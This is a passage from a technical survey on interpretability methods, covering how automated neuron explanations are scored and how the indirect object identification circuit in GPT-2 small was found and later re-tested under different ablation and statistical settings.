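They begin with a neuron that fires on pets and is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The correct explanation, "pet", also has perfect recall, but "animal" has lower precision because the neuron doesn't fire on half of the animals. Precision alone isn't enough either, because it is also perfect for "dog", which misses the cat.

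Oikarinen and colleagues generalize this with two tests, both of which start from correct labels of which inputs contain the concept. The missing labels test deletes half of these labels at random, which makes the explanation too specific. The extra labels test adds the same number of new labels to random inputs, which makes it too general. A metric passed a test if its score fell by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

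They also measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The table gives results for six of the metrics, along with the two label tests on real neurons.

| Metric | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Ranking of known explanations |
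|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation was the best of all the metrics when they computed it on a uniform random sample. When half of the sample came from top activations, correlation failed the extra labels test and ranked explanations slightly worse than recall did. They note that this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with very high simulation scores.

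The failure comes from rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues computed their version of the score from 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept is present in 0.2% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it adds the label to about 0.2% of the others. The chance that any of the 25 random inputs gets a new label is about 5%, so the score usually doesn't change. The same arithmetic applies to the example of the ignored years, which used a smaller sample.

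Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, and the tests don't check whether the labels are right. Oikarinen and colleagues used known labels, whereas OpenAI's method relies on a simulator that may misread an explanation. Human ratings can't simply replace the simulator. Five of the researchers working with Lee rated GPT-4's explanations of neurons with original scores above 0.35, judging from the activations on OpenAI's website. They gave the explanations written with OpenAI's prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5, but explanations of such neurons had an average simulation score of 0.23. The cheap simulator may explain some of this gap, but raters who look mostly at text on which a neuron fires will also tend to miss text on which the explanation wrongly predicts that it fires.

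Using only random text would avoid the bias, but a neuron that fires once in 10,000 tokens would then need a very large sample, which is the problem that led OpenAI to select excerpts. Importance sampling is a compromise in which the tester picks informative inputs more often than chance would, then gives them less weight in the calculation so that the result estimates the correlation on the full dataset. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) applies this to ratings by paid online workers. On a budget of about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation, it used 180 inputs with three raters each. The expected error in the correlation was still 20% to 25%, depending on how the ratings were combined, so even a sound metric gives only a rough score for an individual neuron at that price.

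### Whether newer explainers fix the faults

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would improve the explanations. OpenAI's prompt puts an activation after every token, which makes the text hard to follow and about four times as long. The simplest alternative Lee and colleagues tried shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average went from 0.121 to 0.124, a negligible difference. The new prompt therefore let GPT-3.5 match GPT-4 at less than half the length. Bills and colleagues had likewise found that scores rise only slowly as the explainer gets larger.

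OpenAI's method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal components of language models, offers an explanation type called *oai_token-act-pair*, which is OpenAI's prompt adapted for newer explainers such as GPT-4o. The site applies it to both neurons and features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each of these directions, called features, will represent a single concept, which would address the objection that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis.

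An explanation can be too broad even when the unit it describes is cleaner. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. Like Oikarinen and colleagues, EleutherAI considers OpenAI's simulation score biased towards recall, and it has developed replacements that take less compute. In one, called detection, a language model reads whole passages and decides which ones contain the feature, instead of predicting a number for every token.

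These replacements can have the same weakness. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a method called fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage fit the explanation. The highlights mark the active tokens in passages where the feature is active and random tokens in the others. The score is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage. This is a balanced accuracy, a metric that failed the extra labels test. Given the explanation "the word stop", the model would accept every genuine case and reject nearly every random one, because a random highlight rarely falls on "stop". The explanation would score close to 100% even though it ignores the role of "don't". Catching the mistake would require passages in which "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't" before it.

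An explainer that runs its own experiments could look for such passages. OpenAI partly did this when it had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its explanations using the neuron's responses, which raised the scores. MAIA, a system for vision models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, goes further and can generate and edit images, measure a neuron's response and plan another experiment. Its developers tested the explanations by comparing a neuron's activation on images made to fit the explanation with its activation on unrelated images. Oikarinen and colleagues class this test as close to mean activation difference, which errs in the opposite direction from OpenAI's score. For a neuron that responds to all cats, "black cat" could score as well as "cat", so the test would not show whether MAIA had replaced an overly broad explanation with an overly narrow one.

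*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to explain neurons that respond to more than one concept, which addresses another of OpenAI's stated limitations. It scores its explanations by the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text, the same formula that Bills and colleagues used. This score should reliably detect broad explanations if the held-out text is a large uniform sample, but using a small sample built around top activations would repeat the original problem.

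None of these correlation or accuracy scores measures what a neuron does to the output, and Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly limit their framework to explanations of what makes a unit fire. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes intervention scoring, which judges explanations by the effects of changing a feature while the model runs. Under such a test, an explanation of a neuron that fires on full stops would need to specify whether the neuron helps the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

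## The circuit reported for indirect object identification

A claim about a circuit covers more than OpenAI's explanations of single neurons, because it describes how many components work together to produce one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject.

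### The task and its prompts

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates. Each introduces two people, then repeats one of the names as the subject of a second clause and stops just before the other name would appear. They filled the templates with random choices from 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. They inserted only single-token words so that positions lined up across prompts. Each template came in two versions, one with the repeated name first in the opening clause and one with it second.

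They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because other words such as "the" and "them" are also plausible. The logit difference leaves out those words, so it measures how the model selects between the two names but not what leads it to produce a name at all.

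For the ablations, Wang and colleagues used a second set of prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so no name repeats and there is no single right answer. For mean ablation, they averaged each head's output over these reference prompts, separately for each template because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a name in another. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name is duplicated, since a name repeats in all of them. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, each average came from only about seven reference prompts.

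### One prompt through the circuit

The claimed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. The information it copies from those positions is called the value.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal with the help of previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went" because it followed the first "John". Induction heads normally help a model repeat a sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" again, but in this circuit their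 output indicates the position of the first "John".

The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to". S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", collect the signal, and write it into the queries of the name mover heads. The signal makes the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", rather than split their attention between the names, and they copy "Mary" to the output.

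| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Role given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" to "went" | Produce the duplicate signal by another route |
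| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" to various names | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

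The last two classes are not part of the three-step algorithm. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident in its answers, which would reduce the penalty in training when an answer is wrong.

The workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 28 heads in seven classes, and the paper's ICLR page still gives that figure. The full paper reports 26 and lists each one.

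### How Wang and colleagues found the heads

They worked backwards from the output, using a method they named path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it cannot separate a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct effect on a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the queries of some later heads:

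1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching reference prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with one head's output taken from the reference run and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

On average over more than 200 pairs of prompts, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with the logits as the receiver lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

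Further experiments suggested what the important heads did. The first three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (the correlation was above 0.81). To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed the logits each head would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

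They then found the four S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries as the receiver, and the duplicate token and induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver. They found the weaker members of these last two classes (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) in a separate search on the S-inhibition heads' keys.

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention either to the word "John" or to the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some had different names in the same positions, and others had the first two names in reverse order. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

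| Signal about the name | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a sum of two effects,

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is $+1$ if the position signal is intact and $-1$ if it is inverted, and $t$ is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ for an intact, random or inverted name signal. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Inverting it alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". So the step that the algorithm describes as discarding a repeated name is, inside the network, mostly a matter of avoiding a location. The location seems to be relative, since adding words at the start of the sentence hardly changed the result.

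When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup heads, had begun to do the same job. They kept the eight that had the largest effect after the ablation and were not already in another class. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

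### Three tests of the circuit

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit, which means the model with every head outside the circuit ablated. Let $F$ be the average logit difference over IOI prompts. For the circuit to be faithful, the gap

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, and later papers usually quote this as the circuit recovering 87% of the model's performance.

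A circuit can be faithful and still omit much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either one is enough. A circuit containing only the first would pass the test. The omission shows up when the first route is removed from both, because the circuit then fails and the model still works. Completeness therefore requires

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, where $C\setminus K$ and $M\setminus K$ are the circuit and the model with $K$ ablated as well.

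With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but larger when they built up $K$ one head at a time to find sets with a large gap. The worst set gave a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, and they acknowledged that the circuit fails this test. One of the sets they found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and they could not say what such mixtures had in common.

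Minimality asks whether every head belongs. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that removing $v$ matters once $K$ has gone. Every head passed, but the bar was low, at 1% of the original logit difference. For the backup head 11.9, the best set they found took the score from 0.45 to 0.41. The absolute value also hides the direction of the change. With the other two name movers gone, removing 9.6 *raised* the score from 1.91 to 2.11, so 9.6 counts as necessary on the strength of an effect opposite to its supposed role.

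In its entry for head 9.9, where $K$ is empty, the same appendix gives the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, but the faithfulness result implies about 3.10. At the lower figure, the circuit would recover 74% of the model's performance instead of 87%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, half its size. The simpler circuit leaves out the negative and backup heads and keeps only two heads each from the duplicate token and induction classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It did worse than the full circuit on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, and about equally badly when they searched for bad cases. The case for the other 13 heads therefore rests on the milder completeness tests rather than on faithfulness.

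Finally, they used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

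### Three separate claims

The paper combines three claims into one explanation. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others, and later researchers have tested all three.

One claim is that these heads suffice for the task. The 87% supports this, with some conditions. Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLPs when they tested the circuit, so the 26 heads ran with all 12 MLP layers intact. Ablating every MLP after the first made the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, by 1.1. The score is also an average that depends on how one ablates the rest, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found. "Suffice" can also have different meanings. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-inhibition heads. Those heads don't copy names to the output, so that measure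 presumably leaves the rest of the network running.

Another claim is that the heads carry out the three-step algorithm. Faithfulness can't establish this, because a set of heads could reach the right answer by some other rule. Exactly one name appears twice in each of the original prompts, so "discard the repeated name", "choose the name mentioned least often" and "avoid the position of the first John" all give the same answer. The patching experiments are better evidence, since they trace particular signals between particular heads. Prompts that repeat both names are harder to reconcile with the algorithm, which would discard both and have nothing left to output. The model still ranked the right name higher about 77% of the time, and Wang and colleagues said they did not fully understand what happens on these prompts.

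The third claim is that each head has the role its name suggests. The evidence is strongest for the name movers, whose attention, output and weights all support the label. For several earlier heads, Wang and colleagues also looked at attention on sequences of random tokens, and most behaved as labelled. Head 0.10 did not, although it does attend to earlier copies of names in ordinary text. They also listed checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they had not had time to run. A label that fits on IOI prompts may be too narrow elsewhere. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which reuses the published circuit, calls the negative head 10.7 a copy-suppression head, following a later study of what that head does.

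### The release

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's public weights for GPT-2 small instead of training a model, so anyone who doubts the role of head 9.6 can examine the same head. The model has only 124 million parameters and takes a few lines of code to load. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page shows about 10 million downloads in a month.

The team also released its experimental code in Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer* repository, including scripts for the completeness and minimality tests and the adversarial prompts. The repository describes itself as a one-time code drop and recommends TransformerLens, the library that Nanda used on Othello-GPT, for new work. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* retraces much of the analysis in a browser-based notebook and gets an average logit difference of 3.55 on only eight prompts. The paper prints all 15 templates, and Muhia (2022), an unaffiliated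 researcher, used them to publish *ioi*, a ready-made dataset of the prompts.

OpenAI never released the text it trained GPT-2 on, so outsiders can't retrain it to see whether the same heads form. The closest substitute is five models of the same size that Stanford researchers trained from different random seeds on a public imitation of that text. *The price of knowing how a network computes* ran the IOI task on all five. At the paper's stricter threshold, two or three heads were enough in each model, compared with four in GPT-2 small.

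## Whether the circuit's score survives other ways of measuring it

The 87% score that later papers quote for the IOI circuit comes from one way of isolating its 26 heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept the circuit fixed and repeated the test with other reasonable settings. The score changed a great deal, and under some settings the circuit seemed to do the task better than the whole model.

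The circuit's score is its logit difference (the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John") as a percentage of the model's. At 100%, the two differences are equal. Above 100%, the circuit's difference is larger, and below zero, the circuit gives "John" the higher logit.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment in terms of six choices. The table lists these choices and the options Wang and colleagues used to measure faithfulness.

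| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| What to put in its place | Zeros, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt | Average over reference prompts |
| Where in the sentence | Every token position, or only those the circuit does not name | Specific positions |
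| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one component to another. Ablating head 2.2 as a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating the edge from head 2.2 to head 5.5, as in path patching, changes only what head 5.5 receives.

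Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Their test therefore kept every connection among the 26 heads, including ones the circuit does not contain, such as a direct one from a previous token head to a name mover.

The last two choices combine into four tests. An experimenter can run the model on an IOI prompt and ablate the circuit, which should destroy the model's performance, or ablate everything else, which should preserve it. The experimenter can also run the model on a corrupted prompt and insert activations from the IOI prompt. Inserting them into the circuit should restore the right answer, and inserting them everywhere else should not.

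Two of these tests measure whether the circuit is enough for the task, but they are not equivalent. When the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, information about the names can reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit inside a corrupted run lets the restored information also travel through components outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers all call them faithfulness.

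### The same circuit under different settings

Miller and colleagues varied three of the six choices on the IOI circuit, along with some details of the prompts and the calculation.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, close to 150% on average at the circuit's own positions |
| Use values from single reference prompts instead of averages | Lower, clearly so for nodes but not for edges |
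| Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the repeated name second |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Higher |

The score close to 150% is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim, because ablating edges at the circuit's own positions is the test that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues drew it. At that score, the circuit's preference for the right name is about one and a half times the full model's, so the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour. The connections that this test removes must, on balance, have been reducing that preference. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100% or below zero would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

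The lower scores at every position have a simpler explanation. The published circuit includes each head only at a particular place in the sentence. The duplicate token heads, for example, count only at the second "John". A test that ignores these places measures a different circuit with the same heads.

The number of reference prompts matters because an average over a few sentences still carries traces of the particular names in them, which can disturb the later layers. Each average behind the published score used only about seven prompts. This probably lowered the score, since it rises steadily as the averages become less noisy.

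The order of averaging matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. Suppose that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The two methods give

$$\frac{2+4}{1+5}=100\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\left(\frac21+\frac45\right)=140\%.$$

The first method lets an overshoot on one prompt cancel a shortfall on another. The second heavily weights prompts on which the model barely has a preference. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so neither average is a good summary by itself.

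Scores varied widely across prompts even without the extreme cases, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the mean.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested for this mismatch by checking whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. One IOI circuit agreed with the model on only 14.2% of its errors. Adding 63 more combinations of head and token position raised this to 75.1%. Large gaps remained even when the study replaced the ablated components with learned constants, so a poor choice of replacement value does not explain them. A circuit can therefore score well on average while leaving out most of what causes the model's errors.

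The replacement value can also add information as well as remove it. Miller and colleagues show this with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the activations with averages, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy fell to zero, because that athlete always played a different sport and the inserted values carried information about that sport.

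Some measurements on the IOI task depend much less on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings of GPT-2 small's heads put the known backup heads at the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros as the replacement value and 0.75 with averages. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for other ablated heads, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacement values it tried. Sensitivity to the ablation should therefore be measured in each case. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for its own results by testing the same sets of heads under removal and two directions of patching.

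### How the ablation defines part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that often none of these scores is the correct one until the experimenter specifies what the circuit is supposed to do, and that the choice of ablation is part of that specification.

They demonstrate this on a model whose workings are fully known because it was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "y, x, z", the outputs are 0, 0.5 and 0.33. An attention head in the second layer gathers the letters. It needs each letter's position, which it receives through an edge directly from the input.

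That edge carries the same positions for every string, so replacing its value with the value from another string changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing its value with zeros removes the positions, and the model fails. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the ablation, even when the model and prompts are the same.

An earlier study overlooked this when it tested three automated methods for finding circuits. It used zero ablation to define the "correct" circuit, while the methods used values from other inputs or approximated doing so. The methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the same kind of ablation that the methods used, and adapted two of them to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

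For the IOI task, the equivalent question is whether the circuit should include the components that lead GPT-2 small to predict a name. Averages over the reference prompts preserve the information that a name comes next, so the original test measures only whether 26 heads can choose between two names. Zero ablation tests whether they can both predict that a name comes next and choose the right one. Using averages over ordinary web text would be closer to zero ablation, since they would not preserve the sentence pattern.

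This argument does not excuse every discrepancy. Zero and mean ablation measure different things, so their scores can differ without contradiction, but averaging over more reference prompts only makes the same measurement less noisy. For edges and positions, Miller and colleagues themselves say there is a right choice, because the test should match the circuit that the researchers specified. By that rule, the original test was too lenient about edges, and the matching test is the one that overshoots.

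### Statistical tests of the published circuit

Judging whether a faithfulness score of 87% is impressive also requires knowing what a random part of the model would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the published IOI circuit and five others in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They ablated edges by replacing their values with those from a prompt with different names.

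The researchers began with three strict tests of whether a circuit behaves as an ideal one would. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption they keep unless the data make it implausible.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Rejected, since it does so on 24% |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Rejected ($p=0.01$) |
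| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges | Rejected for some edges |

The independence test compared two lists of scores for the same prompts, one from the full model and one from the model without the circuit. It shuffled one list many times and measured how strongly the two lists were related after each shuffle. The relationship was stronger than in the original order for only about 1% of the shuffles, so the model without the circuit almost certainly keeps some information relevant to the task.

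The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, and nobody knows in advance which those are. Shi and colleagues made some by adding a random path to the circuit and assuming that it contributes nothing. If $s$ is the logit difference, the importance of an edge $e$ is the average change it causes,

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C)-s(C_{-e})\big|,$$

where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without that edge. They compared each real edge with 10,000 random ones. When they then removed the least important edges in order, about 20% of the IOI circuit could go with little effect on its faithfulness.

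The circuit failed all three tests, but the tests are not equally informative. The equivalence test depends only on which of two scores is higher. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail it completely, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass. Of the four circuits in the study that came from trained models, the IOI circuit came closest to passing. The independence test detects any remaining relationship, however weak, and gives little indication of how much of the task the rest of the model could still do.

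The minimality result is more useful, and it probably understates the redundancy. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training programme, explain why in an analysis of Wang and colleagues' criteria. In their example, one node does the whole task, and two others always output $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel out. Removing only one of the two changes the output, so each looks essential, but removing both has no effect. The circuit of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions, and so is the first node alone. Shi and colleagues' test also examines one edge at a time, so it would miss such a pair.

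They then compared the IOI circuit with 100 random ones. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits of the same size, and still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is the best evidence that the published heads are special. A random circuit that large will contain most of the published one but is likely to lack a few important connections.

The reverse comparison worked less well. Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, as expected, but it also did more damage than removing the entire model. That makes no sense if damage measures how much of the task a circuit performs. The problem disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros as replacement values. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement values come from other prompts.

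Their results also illustrate Miller and colleagues' argument that a circuit's score depends on how it is measured. In this set-up, the circuit scored below the model on about three-quarters of the prompts. The same published circuit typically scored well above the model when the measurement used averages as replacement values and tied edges to specific positions.

### Circuits from automated methods

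Wang and colleagues found their heads by hand, over many experiments. Other researchers have written programs that search for circuits automatically, and these programs have settings too. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far those settings determine which circuit is found, using GPT-2 small, the IOI task, and Miller and colleagues' released software library. The study discovers new circuits and does not test the published 26 heads, so it cannot confirm or refute that circuit.

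His motive was regulatory. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how a system works, and circuits are an obvious candidate for evidence of that logic. An auditor could rely on them only if a second analyst, studying the same model with other defensible settings, would give a compatible description.

Mahale varied the objective of the search, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the version of the prompt and the random seed. He took every option from published work and registered his plan before running the main experiment. One of the search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each one into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour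 sits and how widely it is spread.

If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the chance that two different combinations disagree is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is in the early layers and spread over many components. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is in the late layers and in few components. The circuits themselves had little in common. For the median pair, only 4% of the edges in either circuit were in both.

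Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Even when a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one, the two share only 5% of their combined edges. Mahale's counts by size imply that about 41% of all pairs compare a circuit of at most 50 edges with one of at least 1,000, so those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 5%. The 4% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the methods found different mechanisms.

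Mahale controls for circuit size when he compares the statements. Among discovered circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagree, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits are more stable. Without this control, the random circuits looked more stable, with 67.7% disagreement, because a large random circuit touches every component and always leads to the same statement.

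No other single setting made as much difference. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, and fixing the random seed, which here selects the prompts, hardly changed it. Even with size held equal, and with statements that named only the early, middle or late layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, which is still a lot for a document that two auditors are supposed to agree on.

Different circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this when it varied the inputs and kept the task fixed, and all 75 of its circuits beat 100 random sets of edges of equal size. Mahale argues that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts, and his do not. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

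That answer is only partly convincing. A third of his circuits have just 10 edges, and circuits of that size get about 51% of prompts right, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. There is no reason to expect such circuits to agree, and few researchers would offer one as an explanation. But the corrected agreement stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were right about 95% of the time, so the weak circuits don't fully explain the low agreement.

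The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when he published in August 2026. For IOI, the phrase "the circuit for this task" does not identify a single circuit, so researchers have to specify which search, ablation and size they mean.

### Swapping the answer with three heads

A much smaller set of heads can also be called sufficient under a different definition. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026), Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. For example, the base prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" calls for "Mary". The donor prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to" instead and calls for "John".

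They ran the model on the base prompt but replaced a few heads' outputs at the last word with the same heads' outputs on the donor prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred "John". They picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

| Heads swapped, at most | Best success rate in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
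| 2 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% |

The best set of three heads was 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of Wang and colleagues' four S-inhibition heads. The team tested each of the 144 heads alone and in every pair, and none came near a 90% success rate. Three is therefore the minimum number of heads needed to exceed 90% on these prompts.

This result does not mean that 23 of the 26 published heads are superfluous, because the swap leaves the other 141 heads and all the MLPs running on the base prompt. The name movers can still copy a name, and the swapped heads only redirect them from "Mary" to "John". Wang and colleagues' test replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, so the circuit has to detect the repeated name, pass on the signal and copy the other name. Three S-inhibition heads alone would almost certainly fail that test, because they would have no signal to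 read and no name movers to redirect.

Another limit is that the swap changes heads only at the last word. The duplicate token heads and induction heads act earlier, at the second "John", so they could not have appeared in any of the team's sets, however important they are.

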